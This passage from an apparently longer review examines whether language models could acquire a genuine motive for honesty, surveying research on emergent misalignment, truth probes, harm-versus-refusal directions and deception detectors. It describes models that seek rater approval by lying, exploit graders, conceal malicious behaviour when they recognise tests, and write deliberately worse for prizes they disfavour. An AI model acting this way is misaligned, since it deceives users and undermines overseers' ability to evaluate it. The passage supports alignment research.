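Soares and Turner also have different aims. Soares is discussing the original problem of building a system that definitely maximises one simple thing, while Turner wanted only a system that would make a great many diamonds, perhaps while pursuing other goals. Honesty is like Turner's problem in that an honest system doesn't have to maximise anything, but it leaves less room for competing goals. A robot that sometimes plays chess instead of making diamonds will still make a lot of diamonds, while a system that sometimes puts another goal ahead of honesty will lie.

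### Punishing lies before the system can lie well

If the order of training matters, developers might do better to start punishing lies while the system is still bad at lying. Turner makes a similar point about the robot. Early in training, the robot doesn't know that anyone is training it, so it can't approach diamonds just to keep training from changing its other motives.

The argument for training honesty early is that an early system's lies are easy to catch. In an invented example, raters catch 99 of a weak system's 100 lies, but only 60 of a stronger system's 100. The weak system has one successful lie to learn from, which is hardly enough to reveal a pattern. The stronger system has 40, and it may learn from them which lies raters believe. If developers wait until they have the stronger system to train honesty, they may teach it to lie well.

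When raters catch every lie, a system that never lies and one that lies only when it can get away with it both behave honestly, so punishing lies early in training doesn't make reward favour honesty over avoiding detection. The proposal relies on the early system having no concept of what raters can detect, which leaves the concept of a lie as the only suitable one for training to use. The hope is that a motive formed then will last once the system understands its raters better.

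Reward training may come too late to teach a language model honesty before it learns about deception, because by then the model has already read many stories about successful liars. Developers could try to reward honesty during pretraining, before the model has learned much about deception, but it would not have learned much about honesty by then either.

### When raters make mistakes

An invented example may help separate the effect of raters' mistakes from that of training order. Suppose a company asks each of the four systems 1,000 questions. On 980 of them, the raters reward the true answer. On the other 20, the raters share a misconception, such as the one about knuckles and arthritis, so they reject the true answer and reward a false one. A, B and D always give the true answer and receive 980 rewards each. C gives whatever answer it expects the raters to approve and receives all 1,000.

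Reward therefore favours C, but only by 2%. Whether this matters depends on how training responds to it. A single network might contain both a tendency to reject lies and a tendency to seek approval, with the first starting out ten times as strong. On 980 questions the two tendencies lead to the same answer, so we can assume that their relative strength doesn't change. On each of the other 20, the tendency to seek approval grows by 10% relative to the tendency to reject lies. After one pass through the questions, it has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and the tendency to reject lies is still about 1.5 times as strong. After a second pass, the tendency to seek approval is about 4.5 times as strong as the tendency to reject lies.

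If each mistake produced a gain of only 1%, the tendency to reject lies would still be nearly seven times as strong after two passes. Wentworth and Turner disagreed partly about numbers like these. Wentworth expected a tendency that exploits mistakes to grow exponentially, while Turner thought a small proportion of mistakes would do proportionately little damage. The argument from order is a reason to think the tendency to reject lies could start with an advantage, but it doesn't establish whether that advantage would last.

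The kind of mistake also matters. If the raters' 20 mistakes were random, C couldn't predict them, so it would give the true answer and earn 980 rewards like the others. The same would happen if the raters gave no rewards on those 20 questions. As Wentworth pointed out, failing to reward good conduct is less dangerous than rewarding bad conduct.

If the raters make no mistakes, as in the systems' original training, reward favours none of the four. Better raters would remove the pressure towards C without creating pressure towards D. Which system the company gets would then depend on factors such as which concepts the network already has and how easily training can connect them to its choices.

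Contrast cases might solve this problem for shiny stones, but they don't solve it for approval. Developers can show the robot a sapphire and withhold the reward, but they can't penalise an answer for being one they approve of. They could try to surprise C by having a rheumatologist secretly mark the question about knuckles. C would lose a reward if it had expected an ordinary rater, but it might then learn to predict rheumatologists.

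### The trained reporter

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. The owners train a second network, called the reporter, to read the first system's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

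The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. It could translate what the system represents about the diamond, or it could work out what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answers when the camera shows clearly what is happening. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first method gives the answer that the diamond is gone, and the second gives the answer that it is safe. If such photographs fooled the owners during training, the owners will have rewarded the second method for its mistakes.

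The translator resembles B, since its answers match what the system holds true, and the method that predicts human beliefs resembles C. In the 1,000-question example, the company could correct the raters' misconceptions by hiring experts. Hiring experts may not help the owners of the vault, because the system might know things that no human could check.

One suggestion is to favour whichever reporter is simpler. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that this could favour the wrong one. Translating the states of the system that guards the vault may become more complicated as that system becomes more sophisticated, but a model of what a human would believe needn't change much. Having the concept of honesty doesn't obviously help either, since a reporter that resembles C could have it and still mislead people.

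### Game agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested what happens when the intended goal and a proxy coincide throughout training. They trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still skillfully avoiding monsters and jumping over pits.

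Another agent learned to open chests with keys in levels with more chests than keys, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, so it had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake. A third agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it tended to choose the gem, so training had tied its behaviour more closely to colour than to shape.

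These agents learned a proxy broader than a memorised sequence of moves, because they could pursue it in levels they had never seen. They had also started with no knowledge of the world, including coins, so the results fit the claim that reward attaches to whatever is available when there is no suitable concept. The results don't show whether an agent that already had the concept of a coin would have learned to want coins.

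Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. As in the example of the 1,000 questions, a few cases in which two goals called for different actions had a large effect on which one the agent learned. In CoinRun these cases favoured the intended goal, because the game never rewarded the wrong thing.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models are more relevant to the argument from order, because these models do start with many concepts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older language model, further training on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, whereas the original model gave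 no such answers.

If training had strengthened only a narrow habit, the model would have written bad code and otherwise behaved as before. A further test suggested that the code alone wasn't responsible. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the training had little or no effect on the model's other answers. The model learned to write the same kind of code in both cases, but it was deceiving the user only in the first.

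In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about any of them made it broadly misaligned, by which they meant that it expressed malicious intent towards humans or recommended illegal or unethical acts. Training it on good advice about the same subjects didn't have this effect. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

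The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers than to right ones. A score contains much less information than an example of a bad answer, so it is hard to see how scores could have taught the model a new way of behaving. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already represented. The result is one of the better pieces of evidence that reward can attach to broad concepts learned in pretraining.

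The researchers think these notions are kinds of character. While working out their answers, some of the models rewarded for bad advice referred to themselves as having a "bad boy persona". The researchers also found an internal feature that was active in all the misaligned models and responded to toxic characters in text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

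Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this work on four models with public weights. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. In one model, strengthening a single feature that responded to requests for an "evil" assistant raised the rate to 62% without any harmful training.

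Vetter and colleagues also strengthened 50 randomly chosen features in each of three models, to check that interfering with a model doesn't always have this effect. The random features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the features selected for their meaning. But only about a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, so a plausible label is an unreliable guide to what a feature does.

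Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This fits the idea that narrow training works through representations the model already has, although a prediction can succeed without identifying the cause.

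The form of the training data matters as well as its subject. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on these documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training on the same material did after a language model turned it into instructions and responses. Reading about villains may only teach a model more about villains, whereas learning to answer users as a villain teaches it something about how to behave. But the wording the language model introduced could also explain the difference.

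Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They reproduced the original effect by training a model on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice and tried to make it misaligned again. As few as 40 examples of safe advice seemed to restore its good behaviour, and it then resisted the second attempt. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They also found that the training had little effect on how the model responded to harmful requests, which would be surprising if it had acquired a general desire to do harm.

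These results don't support the view that training strengthened only a narrow habit, but they don't show that it gave the models a desire for harm either. Most answers were still acceptable, even from the models that Vetter and colleagues tested. A model may have learned to play a malicious character sometimes, which requires some notion of such characters but not treating harm as a goal. A system like C, which wants approval, could also produce these results. If a grader rewards bad medical advice, such a system might conclude that the grader likes harmful answers and offer more of them on other subjects.

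It is also unclear whether training in good conduct spreads in the same way. The models' rates of misalignment were close to zero both before and after training on good advice. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned GPT-4o, and that the examples could be about an unrelated subject. This is encouraging, but the training may have returned the model to its earlier behaviour without giving it a new motive, and Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check the length of the answers. A better test would start with a model that had always lied freely about many subjects. Researchers would reward it for telling the truth about one subject, then ask it about the others, including questions on which its raters would prefer the lie.

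## Evidence from inside language models

Researchers with access to a language model's weights can read and change every number in its processing, which nobody can do with a brain. A study that helps tell A, B, C and D apart has to establish whether a model represents truth, lying or harm, and whether that representation causes what the model says. C and D both represent lying, so knowing what a model represents isn't enough to tell them apart.

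### How probes and interventions work

As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list usually contains thousands of numbers, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a layer produced only two for each sentence.

1. Researchers give the model many sentences that they know to be true or false, and record the activations. True sentences average (4, 1) and false ones average (1, 1).
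2. They fit a probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Here, weights of 1 and 0 and a threshold of 2.5 would do.
3. They try the probe on new sentences, showing it the activations but not the words. If it labels them correctly, the activations carry information that goes with truth.
4. To intervene, they subtract the false average from the true one, which gives (3, 0). They add this to the activations for a false sentence, so (1, 1) becomes (4, 1).
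5. They let the model finish its processing and check whether it now treats the false sentence as true.

Researchers call (3, 0) a direction because adding it moves the activations a certain way. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare using a probe to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to work out her age. Changing the activations can show whether the model's answers depend on them, if researchers compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions, much as Vetter and colleagues did with random features.

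### Truth directions

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences included ones like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

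Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
2. Coherence: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
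3. Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works for cities, numbers and plants.
4. Use: the model relies on the state in working out what to say.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth. Researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, which are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so the probe might be detecting either of those properties instead. Researchers can test coherence, however, without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't hold that it is both even and odd. Collin Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2022. But a coherent probe could still be detecting something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe.

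To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers could change the state and see whether the model does worse. For example, a model that believes umbrellas keep people dry should recommend an umbrella over a newspaper on a rainy day, but it may recommend the newspaper if researchers push its activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a simpler test of this kind in 2023, asking models whether statements were true while changing the activations that seemed to represent truth. They argued that sufficiently large models represent truth along a direction in their activations, and that changing the activations along this direction changes which statements the models treat as true. But the direction differed somewhat between positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities. Lukas Bürger and colleagues later found two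 directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. A probe that mixed the two would work well on sentences without "not" but fail on sentences with it, which may be what happened to the early probes.

This is fairly good evidence that models represent something close to truth. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because the researchers mostly studied sentences they had given the model. To do what B does, a model must also apply such a representation to an answer it is about to give. Even then, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs are as useful to a model trying to deceive people as to one trying to tell the truth.

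### Conditions for a desire

Friedman and Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, collect several proposals about what would make an internal state a desire. One adds to Stalnaker's definition the requirement that the state have content and effects. Another, which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take from Schroeder, requires only that a system have enough of the usual signs of desire, such as paying attention to relevant information. For example, a model that wanted to be honest might notice a hint that a customer had misunderstood its answer.

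We can also adapt Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Accuracy has no exact counterpart for desire, because Nora's desire for tea isn't mistaken when there is no tea. The nearest equivalent requires the state to represent what the system's actions tend to bring about when its beliefs are true. The other three conditions are easier to adapt.

- Coherence: the state combines with beliefs about means. If a system wants to avoid misleading a customer, and learns that mentioning the inspection would mislead him, it turns against that answer.
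- Uniformity: the same state is at work whether the system is answering questions about cars, giving medical advice or writing a report that nobody will read.
- Use: changing the state changes what the system does about a lie, without changing whether it recognises one.

The condition on use suggests a way to distinguish a desire from a concept. If engineers removed D's desire to avoid lies, D would still recognise a lie but might tell it anyway. If they damaged its concept of a lie instead, D might lie without recognising it.

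There is some evidence that models can represent things they haven't yet brought about. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find internal features for the last word of the second line before the model writes it. According to Friedman and Duede, the philosopher Williams thinks such features plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent, as intentions do. He doubts they involve a commitment, because when a model has settled on "hat", the alternative "cat" still influences the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose plans that leave another option open. Planning to end a line with "hat" is very different from wanting to be honest, but both require a state that guides present choices towards something that hasn't happened yet.

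### Harm and refusal

The most useful experiment for separating a concept from its effect on a model's behavior concerns harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the fixed text between each request and the model's reply.

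To find out what each set of activations represented, the researchers looked at cases where a model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled those for other accepted requests. When a model refused a harmless request, the earlier activations resembled those for other harmless requests, and the later ones resembled those for other refused requests. So the earlier activations seemed to track whether the request was harmful, and the later ones whether the model was going to refuse.

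Zhao and colleagues then calculated a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Pushing Llama 3's activations along either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal.

To separate the two effects, the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm would lead to a "yes". They took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", so the model now judged the request harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

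The refusal direction seems closer to a habit of saying no. By the conditions above, it isn't a desire to avoid harm, because answering "No" in this task doesn't prevent any harm, and a system that wanted to prevent harm would have no reason to do it. The harmfulness direction behaves more like part of a concept or belief, since pushing along it changes the model's judgement and sometimes leads to refusals. Llama 2 and Qwen2 refused much less often when Zhao and colleagues pushed along this direction than when they pushed along the refusal direction, so these models could apparently recognise harm without being strongly motivated by it.

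The harmfulness direction may represent what developers forbid rather than what is harmful, because the harmful requests came from collections that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Harmless requests that contain words like "kill" help to rule out the possibility that the direction responds only to keywords. To distinguish harmful from forbidden, researchers would also need requests that are harmful but permitted, or forbidden but harmless.

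### Moral categories

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for moral concepts in three OLMo models that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The study used six categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to a few basic concerns. The categories are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with its opposite, such as harm or cheating.

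For each category, a probe learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. All six probes reached near-perfect accuracy at some layer of the model. But each was tested on only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

The six directions were more informative than the accuracy. The similarities between them would be near 1 if a model could detect only that a sentence was about morality, and near 0 if the categories were unrelated. In the smallest model they averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral features such as tense and grammaticality. The model seemed to have distinct moral categories with something in common. That might be emotional charge, since Reblitz-Richardson didn't compare the categories with emotional sentences that weren't moral.

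This structure appeared early. Before any training, the probes did no better than chance and the average similarity was 0.06. After 5,000 steps of pretraining, the probes were right 97% of the time and the average similarity was 0.34. This supports Carlsmith's premise that moral concepts are already available when reward training begins, at least for harm. Honesty isn't one of the six categories, and the closest ones to lying are cheating and betrayal.

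Moral dilemmas provide a modest test of whether a model combines these categories. In one example, a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, so care conflicts with authority. The directions for a dilemma's two categories accounted for about 12% of the dilemma's own direction, compared with 4% for a mismatched pair. The model's representation of a dilemma therefore includes some of each category, but the two categories don't account for most of it.

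Two other papers give reasons for caution. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared language models with 251,334 human judgements of how strongly actions in everyday situations belonged to categories such as harm, cheating and betrayal. The models preserved these human categories only weakly. This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's results, because a probe can separate clear examples even if the model groups them differently. When Reblitz-Richardson sorted the activations without using the category labels, the groups barely matched the six categories.

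*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested whether features that look moral respond to moral content, to judgements of any kind, or only to certain words. It found one direction that separated positive from negative answers. In the Llama models, reversing this direction late in the processing reversed most or all of the difference between paired phrases, whether the phrases concerned morality, other norms or plain descriptions. The direction therefore seems to represent verdicts in general, not just moral ones.

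The paper also found that a classifier could usually pick out the moral phrase in a matched pair from a model's internal states. It was right for 89% of pairs, both when it used the output of the components that the researchers had singled out and when it used ten random components. Moral information seems to be spread widely through these models, so finding it in a component is poor evidence that the component uses it. Reblitz-Richardson also changed the moral directions and found effects on what the models wrote, but calls these checks preliminary because they lacked a comparison with random directions.

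### Traits and self-description

Researchers have also looked for directions that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains a method that produces "persona vectors". The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. It automatically collects activations from contrasting responses and subtracts one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector during a conversation strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also use the vector to monitor changes in a model's character.

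A persona vector clearly changes a model's behaviour, but it might do so by changing the model's habits or its desires. Suppose researchers use a vector to strengthen a model's tendency to flatter, then tell the model that its user hates compliments. If it keeps complimenting him, the vector has probably strengthened a habit. If it looks for another way to please him, the vector has done something more like strengthening a desire. The same test could apply to a vector for honesty. A model with a stronger desire to be honest should take more care to avoid true but misleading statements, not just say "to be honest" more often.

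Models can sometimes describe their own traits. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe tendencies they had learned in training but had never been told about. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) calls this ability behavioural self-awareness. An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, and they adjusted their predictions after researchers changed that behaviour. This suggests that the models were drawing on something besides the data.

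To describe a tendency that nobody has named, a model must connect it with a concept it already has, so A couldn't describe its own truthfulness this way. Even if a model can do this, the concept may play no part in producing the tendency. A man can correctly report that he hums while he cooks, even if the concept of humming plays no part in making him hum. C's descriptions of itself would be even less reliable, because it would call itself honest whenever it expected raters to like that description.

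### Concepts a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for states that a model can use flexibly, as a thinker uses a concept. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they estimated how small changes in the activations affect the chance of the model producing that token, either immediately or later, and averaged these effects over a thousand prompts. The results let them list the words that a model is ready to use at any moment, including words that never appear in its answer.

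According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, once "France" is active among these representations, the company's model Claude can name the country's capital, currency or continent. This is close to what Evans's constraint requires, since the same ability to think of France contributes to different thoughts. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

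The results suggest a practical way to distinguish B's check from D's concept. A check that only discards mismatched answers could work entirely outside this set of representations, as early visual processing works outside a person's beliefs. The concept of a lie should be in the set, where the model can use it to judge a witness, explain a joke or reject its own answer. However, the basic form of the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss a more complicated one, such as giving someone a false impression.

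One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing whether the concept of honesty can guide conduct.

1. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect.
2. They didn't train its behaviour when nobody interrupted.
3. Its behaviour without interruptions improved anyway, and words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" became active while it worked.
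4. When they removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

This is good evidence that the representations helped to cause the better behaviour, and that causal role separates D from a system that merely knows what honesty is. It is less clear whether the model wanted to be honest for its own sake. The training taught it what to say if someone asked for its reflections, and a system like C might behave well because it expected to be asked to explain itself. The researchers also removed several ethical notions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of honesty.

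The same method can reveal motives that look more like C's. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the programs that scored it, representations of the words "reward" and "bias" became active. In some safety tests, models represented the situation as "fake" or "fictional". Removing those representations brought out malicious behaviour that the models had otherwise concealed, so their good behaviour in those tests depended partly on recognising that they were being tested.

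### The problem of finding clear examples

To check a method for detecting deception, researchers need cases that are definitely deceptive and cases that are definitely honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have enough of these.

Animals and people can mislead others in very different ways. A stick insect deceives predators with its shape, which it can't change. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues think a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, because it may have learned a response to a name without trying to make Alice believe anything.

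Their example of a model that assesses loan applications is harder to classify. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might just have formed a habit of writing more harshly about those applicants.

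Even what looks like a clear lie from a model may not be one. When researchers give a model a scenario that encourages deception, the model may treat the scenario as a request to play a role. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that it sincerely contradicts its earlier answer.

Honesty raises the same difficulties. To check whether a probe has found D's motive, researchers would need a model that they already knew rejected answers because they were lies. Ordinary truthful answers can't identify such a model, since all four systems give them. Smith and colleagues suggest comparing closely related situations. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden, whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical is informative. Similarly, researchers could vary what a model thinks its user already believes and see whether it changes an answer that would otherwise mislead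 the user.

Friedman and Duede think the problem is more general. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and build her whole argument on it, without believing it. A probe might find the same kind of state for belief and acceptance, because both guide what someone says. We can tell them apart by seeing what she says to her husband that evening, or whether she changes her mind when the stakes change but the evidence doesn't.

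If a probe for "belief" actually detects what a model accepts for the purposes of a conversation, it could classify a lie as honest.

Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers tend to find the concepts they expect. In the Othello research, classifying squares by colour gave very different results from classifying them by which player they belonged to. They compare their advice to start from behaviour with the history of research on electric fish. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered their whole bodies. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested the fish with narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

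Their argument is a good reason to distrust an internal finding that nobody has checked against behaviour in varied conditions. But internal evidence is still needed, because C and D behave alike whenever raters are right, and a capable C might recognise a test in which the raters only seem to be wrong. Researchers can use behaviour to decide where to look for a difference between the two, and an intervention to help find out what produced it.

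### Which of the four systems current models resemble

Current language models are not much like A. They represent whether statements are true, and changing these representations changes their answers. They can also represent features of their own behaviour. This conclusion is fairly secure because it rests on several methods and many models.

Language models also have more than B's check. A model that can use one representation for several purposes, and that represents "honest" while it works, has something much closer to a concept. The evidence for this is good but less direct, because most detailed studies concern truth, harm or morality in general, and nobody has traced the whole concept of a lie inside a model. Several of the models studied are also small or old.

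It is much harder to say whether current models are more like C or D. The clearest evidence for D comes from a model trained to reflect on ethical principles, and some of the clearest evidence for C comes from one trained to exploit its graders. These results make both kinds of motive credible, but we can't tell from them which is more common in ordinary models. None of these studies tested whether an ordinary model would start to lie if only its representation of honesty were removed.

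In the work on harm and refusal, the models had something like a concept of harm, but they sometimes accepted requests they represented as harmful and refused others they represented as harmless. This suggests that a model could understand lying as D does, while much of its truthfulness still comes from habits like B's. A mixture fits the evidence better than any one of the four. Such a model would understand honesty and sometimes be guided by it, but at other times it would answer from habit or say what it expects people to approve of.

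## Evidence from behaviour

Desires usually motivate effort, persist when the usual means of satisfying them fail, and withstand at least some pressure. If Nora wants tea and finds the cupboard empty, she may walk to a shop in the rain, try another if that one is closed, and still want tea after a friend tells her to drink water. The evidence from inside language models doesn't establish whether they are more like C or D, so we can also ask whether their trained tendencies have these effects. Researchers have tested for all three, though only some of the tests concern honesty.

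### Consistent choices

A simple way to find out what someone prefers is to make them choose. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this with language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026).

1. They describe two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas and saving one human, and ask the model which it prefers.
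2. They do this for thousands of pairs, in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out.
3. They give each outcome a number, called its utility. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more often the model should choose the outcome with the higher one.
4. They use the utilities to predict choices that they left out of the calculation.

In this type of model, the chance of choosing outcome i over outcome j is Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/σ), where uᵢ and uⱼ are the outcomes' utilities, σ reflects how much the choices vary, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The predicted chance of choosing i is about 84% when uᵢ exceeds uⱼ by σ, and about 98% when it exceeds uⱼ by 2σ.

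If a model preferred pandas to elephants, elephants to giraffes and giraffes to pandas, no set of utilities would fit its choices. But the utilities predicted, on average, 94% of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman had held out, and the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. *Utility Engineering* also reports that more capable models make more coherent choices.

Some of these preferences are unsurprising, such as ranking elephants above cockroaches, but developers presumably didn't intend others. The models tended to value people from sub-Saharan Africa above people from Western Europe, and two of the models ranked saving an artificial intelligence about as low as saving a cockroach.

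Interpretationists should find this consistency interesting because it makes a model's choices easy to predict. But the choices in these tests have no consequences, and a model may rank outcomes consistently without wanting any of them, just as a judge at a dog show may rank the dogs without wanting to own one. The method also can't distinguish C from D. If researchers asked each to choose between a user hearing the truth and a user hearing a lie, both would choose the truth, though C would do so because it expects approval for that answer.

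### Offering the outcomes as prizes

Zhou and Ackerman therefore tested whether the models would work for the outcomes they had ranked highly. They needed tasks on which a model could do better by trying harder. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, telling models to try harder made no difference to their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but did improve some kinds of writing. The researchers therefore chose persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

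In a typical trial, a model had to write an essay arguing that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. According to the prompt, the essay would be entered in a competition, and if it won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model wrote one essay for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told about the outcomes, then judged which essay was better.

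The researchers compared 8,400 pairs in this way. Leaving out ties, the text written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The preferred prize made no reliable difference for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. The models also didn't do better when the gap between the two prizes was larger. The slope of the win rate against the gap was 0.0040, with a 95% interval of −0.0123 to 0.0203. Even a prize of saving 1,000 people didn't improve the writing compared with a contest that had no stated prize.

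Exhortation worked much better. When every text competed for the same prize, help for a children's hospital, telling the model to use the greatest possible care produced the better text 77% of the time, and calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61% of the time. So the models could write better, and the judges could detect the improvement.

The result bears directly on Stalnaker's definition of desire, under which a model that wants to save the pandas, believes a better essay will save them, and can write a better essay should write one. The models apparently didn't write better essays, so either they didn't believe in the prize or their ranking wasn't a desire in Stalnaker's sense. The result also makes it harder to count the ranking as a desire on Fodor's view. The models may well have represented the pandas, but that representation didn't combine with what they knew about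 the contest to guide their writing.

However, effort may not mean the same thing for a language model as for a person. A person may need a reason to write a careful essay because doing so is tiring, but a model has no obvious equivalent of tiredness. The exhortation may have worked by changing how the model interpreted the request, which would fit with the texts being longer and using rarer words. If so, the experiment showed that models follow instructions about quality, but not that they do anything resembling trying harder.

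The experiment can't distinguish between A, B, C and D, because nothing in it depends on honesty. A different prize might help, such as having the company correct something false that the model had told a customer. D might then have a reason to write well, because it can recognise that its earlier statement was a lie. B wouldn't, because it stops checking an answer once it has sent it.

### Why harmful prizes made the writing worse

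Zhou and Ackerman also offered prizes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, such as research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write anything, and the researchers excluded these cases. The remaining texts won only 40.5% of the time (95% interval 35.7% to 45.3%) against texts written for a contest with no prize. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, which won about 30% of the time.

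A model that wanted to prevent the weapons research would have a reason to write badly, because losing the contest would stop the funding. This looks like a desire on Stalnaker's definition. It also seems significant that the models responded to outcomes they had probably learned to avoid, but not to the preferences revealed by paired choices. Preferred prizes seemed to help in only one group of pairs, and that result fits this pattern. According to the researchers' post, it came entirely from prizes that were political policies, and the models appeared to be writing worse for policies they ranked low, not better for ones they ranked high.

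A trained aversion to lying might work in a similar way. D wants to avoid something, so the response to biological weapons is more relevant to D than the lack of effort for pandas.

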